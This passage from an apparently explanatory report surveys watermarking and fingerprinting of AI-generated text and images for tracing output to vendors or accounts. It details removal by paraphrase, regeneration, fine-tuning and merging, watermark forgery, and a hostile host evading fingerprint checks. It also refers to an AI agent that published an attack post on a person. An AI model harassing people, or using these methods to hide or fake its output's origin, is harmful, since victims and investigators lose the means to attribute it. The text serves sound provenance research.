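In *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether simple account marks work at scale, without considering collusion. They gave each of 100,000 simulated users a 64-bit mark and put it into 100 generated images per user. To attribute an image, they read its mark and found the user with the closest one, but they only accepted the match if at least 90 percent of the bits agreed, or 58 of 64. They also chose marks that differed from each other as much as possible, so an image that passed the threshold for one user could not be equally close to another.

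The method worked very well on unaltered images. Even for the user with the lowest rate, more than 94 percent of images were traced correctly, and the average in one set-up was 99.8 percent. One experiment with a million users gave similar averages. Ordinary compression had little effect on attribution until it visibly degraded the image. But an attacker who had the software that reads the mark could reduce attribution to zero with no loss of image quality.

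The false detection rate was close to zero, but the team measured it on only 1,000 images that AI had not generated. That sample is too small to reveal an error rate as low as one in 100,000, which a vendor checking images from all over the internet would need to know about.

Each additional account also makes a false match more likely, because its mark is another one that an unmarked image could match by chance. If the bits read from an unmarked image were fair coin flips, the chance of matching any one of 100,000 marks this closely would be about one in two million. With 100 million accounts it would be about one in 2,200. Jiang and colleagues found that real bits are not fair coin flips, so the true rates may well be higher. Fu and Russell (2025) analysed the same effect in text in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*. They propose putting two watermarks in each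 text, one to detect that a model wrote it and another to identify the user, so that adding users doesn't make detection less reliable.

*Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) tested nine existing schemes, with marks 30 to 100 bits long, against users who collude by averaging their copies of the same image. With two colluders, the best scheme identified both in 36.5 percent of trials. With five, no scheme ever identified all of them, though some of the five may still have been identified. This test is harsher than Boneh and Shaw's, which requires identifying only one colluder.

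VectorMark gives each account a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space instead of a string of bits. Two random directions in that space are almost always nearly perpendicular. When K colluders average their marked images, they roughly average the directions too, and the result has a similarity of about 1/√K to each colluder's direction. For ten colluders that is 0.32, while the similarity to an innocent account's direction is typically within about 0.03 of zero. In a registry of a million accounts, VectorMark identified exactly the right ten colluders in 98.0 percent of trials and accused someone innocent in 1.1 percent. The share of exact identifications fell to 52.1 percent with 15 colluders and 0.7 percent with 20.

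VectorMark works with only 1,024 numbers partly because it keeps the strength of each number instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. In one comparison on the same images, rounding cut exact identification of ten colluders from 97.4 to 62.4 percent. But Tardos's proof covers anything colluders might do within the marking assumption, while VectorMark's results cover only the attacks its designers tried. VectorMark did worse when colluders combined their copies in ways other than averaging. An attack designed against it, which needed no secret keys, reduced exact identification to zero at its strongest setting, though it also damaged the image considerably.

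### Marking text by account

Users who collude rarely have two versions of the same generated text to compare, but they can still combine passages. Cohen and colleagues describe three users who write a legal brief together, each borrowing from their own conversations with a model and adding edits. The researchers' scheme is meant to identify at least one of the three without accusing anyone outside the group.

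A vendor can build a tracing code from ordinary watermarks, which show only whether a text is marked. For each position in the code, the vendor has two secret keys, one for 0 and one for 1. It marks each block of an account's text with a key chosen according to that account's codeword. An investigator can later test for each key's mark to recover the codeword. If all the colluders have a 1 at some position, none of them receives text marked with that position's key for 0, which is how the marking assumption carries over to text.

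This method also needs a lot of text. The investigator needs enough blocks to recover most of the code, but blocks are assigned to positions at random, so some positions receive several before others receive any. A 20-position code can distinguish a million accounts if none collude, but it could need about 200 blocks to reduce the chance of missing a position to one in a thousand. With collusion, the number of blocks needed grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders, and the code that Cohen and colleagues rely on has, in their words, "very large constants". An agent that publishes for weeks might produce enough text, but MJ Rathbun's 1,100-word post almost certainly would not have been enough on its own. Adding the code doesn't weaken ordinary detection, because one block is still enough to detect that the model wrote something.

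Attribution needs far less text if one account acts alone and nobody edits the output. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that it then takes about ln(N/δ)/h tokens (words or pieces of words), where N is the number of accounts and δ is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. The entropy rate, h, measures how unpredictable each token is. Predictable text needs more tokens because a mark can only go where the model has a choice. A model reciting the Gettysburg Address correctly has no choice of words, so its answer can't carry a mark.

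With a million accounts and a one-in-a-thousand error rate, the logarithm is again 20.7. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, each token is one of two symbols, with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, so the entropy rate is 0.325 and about 64 tokens would be enough. But their method has to match the text token for token, and they leave open whether any method can achieve this rate on edited text. They also prove that texts in a certain range of lengths are long enough to show that a machine wrote them but too short to show which account they came from. If an agent sends its victim short messages, they may usually fall in this range.

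In *QuantileMark* (2026), a scheme for embedding identifiers in text, only the model's provider can extract the identifier and link it to a user. This protects users from surveillance by strangers, but a victim has to ask the provider to identify the account. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the identifiers. It also warns against using a detected mark as the only evidence in high-stakes cases, because editing and paraphrasing can affect the mark.

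### Content written afresh

All the guarantees of tracing codes depend on the marking assumption, which holds for people who cut, mix and recombine marked copies but not for someone who rewrites a marked text in new words. That person can change every position, including those where all the colluders' copies agree, without knowing where the marks are. A longer code doesn't help, because the new text contains no part of the code.

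Cohen and colleagues build this limit into their theorem, which covers a text only if it closely resembles enough blocks of the model's output. Nurlanov and colleagues measured the limit for images. When five colluders averaged their copies and passed the result through one image-compression model, VectorMark still identified exactly those five in 98.0 percent of trials. When they had the image generator Stable Diffusion redraw the averaged image instead, the rate was zero. The redrawn image differed noticeably from the original, which would matter to someone pirating a photograph but much less to someone who only needs a picture that makes the same point.

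## Watermarks in generated text and images

Per-account codes remain mostly a research topic. With the simpler watermarks in commercial use, a company puts the same kind of mark into every customer's output, and its detector estimates how likely it is that the company's model produced a given text or image. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the available methods for text into five groups: watermarks, structural marks, metadata, logs, and detectors that need no mark. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen watermarks for text.

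### Hiding a pattern in word choice

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. Often several tokens would be suitable. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", with hardly any difference to readers. A text watermark influences many such small choices.

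Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that much later research builds on. It repeats four steps for every token:

1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator selects part of the vocabulary, for example a quarter of it, as the "green list" for this position.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
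4. The software draws the next token in the usual way, using the changed scores.

A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight in the draw by e², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50 to 88 percent. The bonus makes little difference when one token is almost certain. If "4" has a 99.9 percent probability of following "2 + 2 =" and is not green, its probability falls only to about 99.3 percent.

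Anyone with the key can later reconstruct every green list and count the green tokens, without running the model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the resulting score as

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of them that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens, purely by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so z measures how many standard deviations the text is above what chance would produce.

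Suppose γ is 0.25, each word is one token, and a model writes 200 words, 90 of them green. About 50 would be green by chance. The table compares that text with an edited version and a much shorter message.

| Text | Green words | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 90 | 50 | 6.12 | 6.5 |
| The same text with half the words replaced | 70 | 50 | 6.12 | 3.3 |
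| 20-word message, same share of green words | 9 | 5 | 1.94 | 2.1 |

In the edited text, 45 of the 100 surviving words are green, and about 25 of the 100 new words are green by chance. Unmarked text would match the first result less than once in a billion tries and the second about once in a thousand. It would match the third about 4 percent of the time, far too often to support an accusation. If a vendor allowed a false positive rate of 0.0025 percent, the strict limit that Dao and colleagues derived, the threshold would be a z of about 4.1. Only the unedited 200-word text would reach it. A text with the same share of green words would need to be about 80 words long to do so.

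The calculation for the edited text is optimistic. It holds if someone replaces one continuous half of the text, or if the green list never changes, as in a later variant that Cohen and colleagues describe. In the original scheme, each list depends on the preceding words, so replacing a word also changes the list used to check the next one. If each list depends on one preceding word and someone replaces half the words at random, only about 50 of the 200 positions keep both their original word and their original list. The expected number of green words is then 60 and z is 1.6. Unmarked text would score at least that high about 6 percent of the time.

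A vendor can make the mark stronger by shortening the green list or increasing the bonus, but this somewhat reduces the quality of the writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z-score above 5 from only 35 tokens, using a bonus of 2 and software that compared several possible continuations before choosing one.

### The watermarks companies use

Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarks text, images, audio and video. The text version uses a tournament instead of a green list. The model draws several candidate words according to its usual probabilities, and software pairs them off. In each pair, a score computed from the key and the preceding words decides which candidate advances, and the winner of the final round becomes the next word. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50 percent probability and the model draws two candidates. If the key scores "grey" higher, "grey" wins unless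 both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to 75 percent. Other keys score "overcast" higher, and averaged over all keys, each word keeps the probability that the model gave it.

OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, also uses a key and the preceding words to bias the random choice of the next word. Li Xiang, the textGrain paper's first author, said in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that in some earlier methods the key and the preceding words fully determined the next word, so repeated requests could produce less varied answers. textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up.

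The image version of SynthID adds a watermark to finished pictures, so it does not depend on the image generator. This is convenient for a company with many models or partners. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes one neural network that changes the image invisibly and another that detects the change without the original. Google used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames in about two years. By October 2026 the total was 180 billion pieces of content, including partners' output, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

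Those partners include some of Google's main competitors. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Apple's models had not yet joined in October, when *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that they would "soon". OpenAI has put SynthID into its images since May 2026 and its audio since July (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It wanted a mark that could survive screenshots and file conversions, which can remove an image's signed metadata.

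For text, the vendors have made different choices about whose output to mark:

| Vendor | Text watermark | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | On by default worldwide, including for software that calls the model directly |
| OpenAI | textGrain | On by default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; for business customers who call the model through its API, off unless they turn it on |

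Operators of agents usually reach a model through an API, the vendor's interface for other software. On OpenAI's API, an operator can leave the watermark off, so an agent's text may never have had one. Anthropic gives operators less control. By December 2026, every model listed in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* had a text watermark, though six older models may not produce it reliably if the operator changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

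Mistral, a French AI company, described another text watermark in December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that its detector found 91 to 95 percent of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

### What the makers claim and disclaim

Vendors are most confident in claiming that watermarks don't noticeably reduce quality. Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant change in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic reports no effect on Claude's writing in its own tests, and OpenAI found no meaningful loss on standard benchmarks.

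*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where word choice is more limited. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

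Anthropic gives similar warnings about short passages, factual text and code. If Claude only corrects an essay's grammar, it may add too few new words to hold a detectable mark. Code usually has to be exact, so most of the mark ends up in places such as comments. These limits matter for agents, which write a lot of code and many short messages. Some of the highest false positive rates that Dao and colleagues found for SynthID were also on code.

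Outsiders have trouble confirming even that a text watermark is present. In September 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has a watermark, using a published method that does not need the key. The method found no watermark in any of ten set-ups, although it did detect SynthID-Text in an open model where Desyatirikov had turned it on.

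One possible explanation is that SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the words before it have already occurred, and some versions may count words in the user's prompt as well as the answer. A test that asks the model to copy a phrase would then be checking words the software had left unmarked. Desyatirikov showed that this happens in the open model but could not tell whether Anthropic's software works the same way.

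In a redesigned test, Fable's word choices shifted with the preceding text about five to eight times as much as those of two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and refused some versions of the question more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift as large as Fable's. After Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models, one of them showed the same shift without refusing any requests. A real watermark is probably the best explanation, but the public still largely has to trust vendors about how well their text watermarks work.

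### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove it without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two premises hold:

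1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a new answer to a request is as good as the marked one.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

An attacker can almost always get an answer that is at least as good as the original and very probably has no watermark.

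A watermark detector can count only a small minority of good answers as marked, because otherwise it would constantly flag people who had never used the model. An attacker who changes a marked answer enough, while keeping it good, ends up with a nearly random good answer, which is almost certainly unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or even to know which watermark the vendor uses, and can use software weaker than the vendor's model.

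The new text can differ in meaning from the original. For example, a student who wants to submit a machine-written essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade. The attacker's task is therefore easier than paraphrasing, which has to preserve the meaning.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the argument on three text watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant with a fixed green list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third design. All three final scores are too low to distinguish the text from unmarked writing. GPT-4 compared each altered text with the original on a scale from −1, a strong preference for the original, to +1. The ratings averaged between −0.07 and −0.09, so the loss of quality was slight. The same approach removed the watermarks of two image schemes.

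### Replies to the theorem

One reply to the theorem is that its premises may not hold. Some requests have few good answers, and small changes to a bank transfer instruction or a working program are likely to break it. But such outputs also leave little room for a watermark, and Zhang and colleagues point out that if only one good answer exists, nobody can watermark it. The reply is stronger for something like a long technical report, where the wording can vary but the attacker may not be able to recognise a mistake. Even there, the premises were expected to become easier to satisfy as models improved, because checking an answer is usually easier than writing one. Today's models can assess text much better than those available in 2023, so this reply has probably become weaker for ordinary prose.

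Rewriting also takes effort. An operator whose agent sends thousands of messages has to process each one again, which adds delay, expense and possible errors. The rewriting model may add its own watermark. Anthropic says, for example, that a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark because Claude chooses every word. An operator who used one vendor's marked model to disguise another's text could lead investigators to the wrong company. To avoid both marks, the operator needs to rewrite the text with a model that doesn't add one. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026) notes that many publicly available models still produce unmarked content.

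The most persuasive reply is that many people never try to remove a watermark. Zhang and colleagues accept that, except against a determined attacker, weak watermarks can keep generated text out of training data, make misinformation harder to produce and trace exact copies. MJ Rathbun's post attacking Shambaugh apparently went out unedited, and it was several times longer than the passages in which OpenAI's detector finds 95 percent of watermarks. If one model had written the whole post and its vendor had been watermarking text at the time, an ordinary watermark would probably have been enough to identify the vendor.

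### How much survives editing

OpenAI's own tests show how quickly editing weakens a text watermark. In 400-token passages, with a target false positive rate of 1 percent, detection fell as follows, according to 樊:

| Share of words replaced with synonyms | Share of passages detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10 percent | 66% |
| 25 percent | 17% |

The steep fall is unsurprising when each check depends on several neighbouring words. Desyatirikov ran SynthID-Text on the open model with each choice depending on the four preceding tokens. A check then works only if the chosen token and the four before it all survive. Replacing 10 percent of tokens at random leaves 59 percent of the checks intact, and replacing 25 percent leaves 24 percent. textGrain may use a different number of preceding tokens, but the tokens' chances of survival multiply in the same way.

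A watermark in a long text can survive some editing, because people who paraphrase tend to leave fragments of the original wording. In tests from 2023, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that a watermark was still detectable after strong paraphrasing by people once the detector had seen about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. An agent's long report might therefore remain traceable to a vendor after a careless rewrite, but its emails would be too short.

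*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, by Omidi, Dong and Wang, reports completely breaking SynthID-Text without access to its internal workings. The proof covers a detector that averages the scores from every round of SynthID-Text's tournament. Google also provides a statistical detector that can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", so the result may not apply to every system in use.

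Image watermarks have survived everyday changes better than text watermarks have. A picture has far more places to hide a signal than a paragraph does, and designers can train the network that reads the watermark on compressed, resized and cropped copies. Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID made for partners against other methods that add watermarks to finished images. This version left the fewest visible flaws and, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, missed the fewest altered images.

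Regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the picture, is much more damaging, and VectorMark failed against it in tests by Nurlanov and colleagues. An invisible mark has to be a small change to the image, so a model that redraws the picture replaces the mark along with the fine detail. Earlier theoretical work, which Zhang and colleagues review, proved that attackers can erase such marks if the marking software may alter each finished image only slightly.

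Several people have said they can remove Google's SynthID watermark from images, and Google maintains that none of their methods works. Google's own researchers are more modest. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

### Forgery

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, distinguish watermark forgery from removal by what happens to the hidden message. Removal makes the message the detector recovers as different as possible from the original, and forgery makes it match a message the attacker chose. Both must leave the content usable.

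An attacker can sometimes forge a text watermark without stealing the key. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* cites the group's earlier finding that an attacker could learn several leading text watermarks from a model's answers alone. The attacker could then write any number of fluent texts that passed the detector, including harmful ones that would appear to come from the vendor. SynthID-Text was harder to forge with the same method, but the researchers did not adapt the method to it, and a forger who did might have more success.

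A genuine watermark can also mislead. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a person writes a threatening letter and has a model translate it, the translation has the vendor's mark even though the person wrote the threat. Someone can also add a sentence to a marked text, and if the mark survives, the detector will link the vendor to a sentence its model didn't produce.

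A detected watermark is reasonable evidence that a model produced much of the wording, but it does little to establish who was responsible for the content. An investigator would need the vendor's record of the model's original answer to find out what someone changed.

### Why public detectors are difficult

A victim would benefit from being able to check a suspicious message without asking the vendor. But detecting the vocabulary watermark requires the same key that the vendor uses to make it. If the vendor published the key, anyone could produce marked text, and someone trying to remove the mark could check whether each attempt had worked, which is the same help that Felten warned about in copy protection.

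*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an image watermark could survive everyday changes, resist forgery and be detectable by anyone. Signed metadata already resists forgery and can be checked by anyone, but it is easily lost. Existing watermarks survive everyday changes.

The first scheme by Fairoze and colleagues takes the obvious approach of hiding a digital signature inside the image. Each pixel's colour consists of numbers from 0 to 255. Software ignores the last binary digit of each number, signs a summary of everything else, and writes the signature into those last digits. No colour value changes by more than 1, so the picture looks the same. Anyone with the public key can extract and check the signature, and nobody can sign a different picture without the secret key. But ordinary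 compression changes the last digits and destroys the signature.

Using a more robust watermark to hold the signature creates another problem. Compression also changes the picture that the vendor signed, so the signature no longer matches. The vendor would have to sign something that stays the same when the image changes slightly. Fairoze and colleagues propose an embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture and that should be similar for all images that look alike. The vendor signs the embedding and hides both the embedding and its signature in the image with a robust watermark. A public detector then makes two checks:

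- The signature must be valid for the hidden embedding.
- The hidden embedding must be close to one that the detector computes afresh from the picture.

Fairoze and colleagues prove that the scheme works if its components do. The weak component is the embedding. If a forger can make a different picture with nearly the same embedding, the vendor's signature will appear to cover that picture too. They found that the best available image models were vulnerable to this attack. Better models tended to be somewhat more resistant, so future ones might be good enough, but in early 2025 they considered the scheme impractical.

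The underlying difficulty is that robustness conflicts with unforgeability. The designer must decide which changes are harmless, and a forger looks for a harmful change that the software classifies as harmless. Even if the scheme worked, its definition of robustness covers only accidental damage, not deliberate attacks by someone using the public detector. For text, Ren and colleagues also described combining a public detector with an unforgeable mark as an unsolved problem.

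Google and OpenAI have settled on a compromise for images and audio. They let anyone upload a file and get an answer, but keep the detector and its secrets on their own computers. Google limited its checking service to testers and partners until October 2026, when it opened the service to everyone. Attackers can still learn from the service's answers, though a company can limit how many files each person submits, a precaution Gowal and colleagues discuss.

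Access to text detectors is narrower. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, and cites the risk of missed marks and false positives as its reason for limiting access. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and fact-checkers, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. An individual in Shambaugh's position would have to persuade someone with access to run the check.

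### A vendor's name, but no account

A positive result from one of these detectors identifies a vendor, or at most one of its models. Vendors that use the same technology can still have separate marks. For example, OpenAI's public tool looks for SynthID marks that come from OpenAI, and Anthropic's key does not detect another company's text. Anthropic's text mark indicates that Claude was probably involved but does not identify the customer, and OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a mark. Watermarks with room for a longer message could hold an account code. Gowal and colleagues say the message in SynthID's image watermark can help distinguish users, among other things, but the public tools do not identify them.

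A negative result from a watermark detector rules out very little. OpenAI warns that its tool does not detect content from other companies' models, and any watermark from its own models may have disappeared. Investigators who don't know the vendor therefore have to try several detectors, and each one adds a chance of error. If five vendors' detectors each have an independent 1 percent false positive rate, there is almost a 5 percent chance that at least one will wrongly find a watermark in an unmarked text.

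Knowing the vendor still helps investigators, because they then know whose records to search for the account. Encoding the account in the watermark would save that step, but vendors would have to change what they have promised their customers. Anthropic tells users that nothing in the watermark or its key could reveal who they are, which organisation they belong to or what they discussed with Claude.

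## Marks and fingerprints when the adversary holds the model

The text watermarks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic work only while the vendor runs the software that chooses each word. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, can run the model with ordinary software that adds no watermark. For this reason, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes most watermarking research as inapplicable to open-weight models.

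Image generators have had the same problem. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator, came with a watermark that its software added as a separate step. According to *The Stable Signature* (2023), users could switch it off by changing one line of source code.

Some developers train the watermark into the model's weights, so there is no separate watermarking step for an adversary to skip. Others try to recognise the model afterwards by its fingerprint, a natural or implanted pattern in its answers or weights.

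### How good open-weight models are

How many agents escape vendors' watermarks depends largely on how much an operator gives up by using an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, with the best closed models able to handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones could. The gap is somewhat wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

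An operator who wants to avoid vendors therefore has to use a model a few months behind the best. That lag matters for the most difficult intrusions, but an agent doesn't need the best model to harass someone or publish a hostile blog post. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

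Some people who use open-weight models have a company run them. Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which according to Cloutier and colleagues is twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026. These companies may have a log of what an operator did, so the hardest cases are operators who run the model themselves.

### Training a watermark into the weights

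The last layer of a language model multiplies h, a list of numbers representing the text so far, by a matrix U to get the scores for the next token. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, add a second matrix, ΔW, to U before the developer publishes the model. The scores become

(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh,

where Uh gives the ordinary scores and ΔWh gives the watermark's bonuses. Anyone who runs the published model gets the changed scores, whatever software they use to choose the words.

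The added matrix does three things in one multiplication:

1. It maps h into a space where passages with similar meanings are close together.
2. It uses the position in that space to select, approximately, one of a fixed set of green lists.
3. It adds a bonus to the scores of the tokens on that list.

The original green-list scheme derives each list from the exact preceding words. This scheme uses their meaning instead, so a paraphrase tends to produce the same lists and keep more of the mark.

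To check a text, the developer divides each token's probability under the marked model by its probability under the original. The score is the average logarithm of these ratios. If the marked model gives "grey" a probability of 30 percent and the original gives it 20 percent, "grey" contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Tokens that the mark made less likely contribute negative values. The developer has to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone with both versions could work out the mark. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

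In tests on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, OpenStamp detected at least 99.5 percent of 200-token continuations of scientific papers and books, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. After another model paraphrased the marked text, OpenStamp detected 91 percent of passages from one of the tested models and 79 percent from the other, at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Those false positive rates apply only to text like the samples used to set the thresholds. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the typical score of unmarked text varies with its source, so their test has no error rate that holds for all text. Dao and colleagues found the same weakness in SynthID.

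The best-known scheme for images is Stable Signature. Many image generators first produce a compact numerical description of a picture, which a component called a decoder then turns into pixels. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes the scheme's training in two stages. The developer first trains one network to hide a string of bits in pictures and another to read it, then retrains the generator's decoder until the reading network finds the same chosen string in every picture the decoder produces.

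Each string needs its own decoder. *METR* (2024), a paper about marking images with many different messages, describes this as unworkable for a service that wants to mark pictures with millions of user IDs. This matters less for a published model, which needs only one string. But the mark is only in the decoder, so it lasts only as long as later users leave the decoder unchanged.

### How long the mark lasts

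People routinely modify open-weight models after downloading them. In early 2025 Hugging Face hosted almost 200,000 edited versions, with more than 200 million downloads. Three kinds of change are especially common:

- Compression makes a model smaller, either by storing each weight less precisely or by setting some weights to zero.
- Merging blends the weights of two or more models to combine their skills.
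- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new material, such as mathematics or German.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether text watermarks survive these changes. They marked Llama 2 7B in several ways, modified it, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of passages in which they detected the mark, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. In the first method, the developer trains the model to imitate another model that has a green-list watermark. In the second, GaussMark, the developer adds small secret random changes to some of the weights.

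| Change to the marked model | Imitation of a green-list watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits each | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge weighted 90 percent towards the original | 4% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

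Compression does little damage because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on unmarked text teaches the model to write without the mark. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the 4 percent detection rate in the table is no better than chance. The result for mathematics also understates the loss, because the test passages were general prose and the mark faded faster when the fine-tuned model wrote about mathematics.

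More training on watermarked text makes the watermark somewhat easier to detect after fine-tuning. In an experiment with the much smaller GPT-2 architecture, Gloaguen and colleagues trained on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After fine-tuning on web text, detection was 79 to 84 percent, compared with 73 percent for the shorter training. They doubt that the gain would justify the expense for a large model.

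Research in 2026 has made watermarks more durable but has not solved the problem. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) blend the marked model with its unmarked original at each training step and adjust the weights so that the blend still produces the mark. For one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. Merging two fine-tuned copies could also partly restore a mark that fine-tuning had weakened.

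In the same study, fine-tuning still reduced average detection from about 98 percent to 15–25 percent on the subject of the new training and to 28–40 percent on other subjects.

OpenStamp did better in a test by Bakshi and colleagues. After fine-tuning a marked model to follow instructions, they still detected the mark in all of its continuations of news passages, but in only 70 percent of its answers to instructions. The 70 percent figure is more relevant to agents, which mostly follow instructions. When the researchers simulated an attempt to erase the mark through further training, every watermark they tested weakened, though OpenStamp lasted longest.

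Most of these losses came from changes people make for ordinary reasons, so a watermark in the weights can disappear without anyone knowing it was there. The impossibility theorem of Zhang, Edelman and colleagues still applies when someone rewrites the text afterwards. Finding the mark shows at most that someone used this model or a descendant of it. Anyone can run the published model and make it write harmful text, so Gloaguen and colleagues don't treat forgery as a separate problem for open-weight models.

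### Implanted questions and answers

Developers use fingerprints mainly to check whether a company is using their model without permission. They can train the model, before release, to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspect service later gives the same answer, it is probably running that model or a version of it. The tester only needs to know the question and answer and be able to query the service.

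Accidental matches appear to be rare. *FPEdit* (2025) measured a false positive rate of 0 percent when testing whether ordinary user requests would trigger its fingerprints. It also found that merging a fingerprinted model with a clean one generally made the fingerprints less likely to survive, especially when the clean model's share was larger.

Fine-tuning can remove fingerprints altogether. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested two earlier schemes on three models and then fine-tuned the models on French conversations. One scheme's fingerprints disappeared from all three models. The other's disappeared from two and worked 40 percent of the time in the third. The paper proposes replacing fixed answers with a statistical watermark that appears only when someone asks about certain subjects. That fingerprint survived fine-tuning in all three models and also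 survived the paper's other tests.

A fingerprint is much less likely to survive when the company running the model is trying to hide which model it is. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a hostile host, most of which implant the fingerprint in the model. They assumed that the host had the weights and knew how the scheme worked, but didn't know the secret questions or have another model of equal quality. The developer could only question the model through the host's service.

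The host evaded every check under eight of the ten schemes, 94 percent under a ninth, and 65 percent under the tenth, which used a statistical watermark. The model remained almost as useful to ordinary customers. Developers had tested most of these schemes against fine-tuning or merging, but good results against these ordinary changes were a poor guide to performance against an adversary.

### Natural patterns in answers

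Models also have habits that nobody deliberately added. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow. GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20 trials, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red in all 20. It takes several such questions to tell many models apart. If one candidate answers a question with "blue" 90 percent of the time and another does so 10 percent of the time, a "blue" answer favours the first by nine to one. Three independent answers that each favour it by that much would together favour it by 729 to one.

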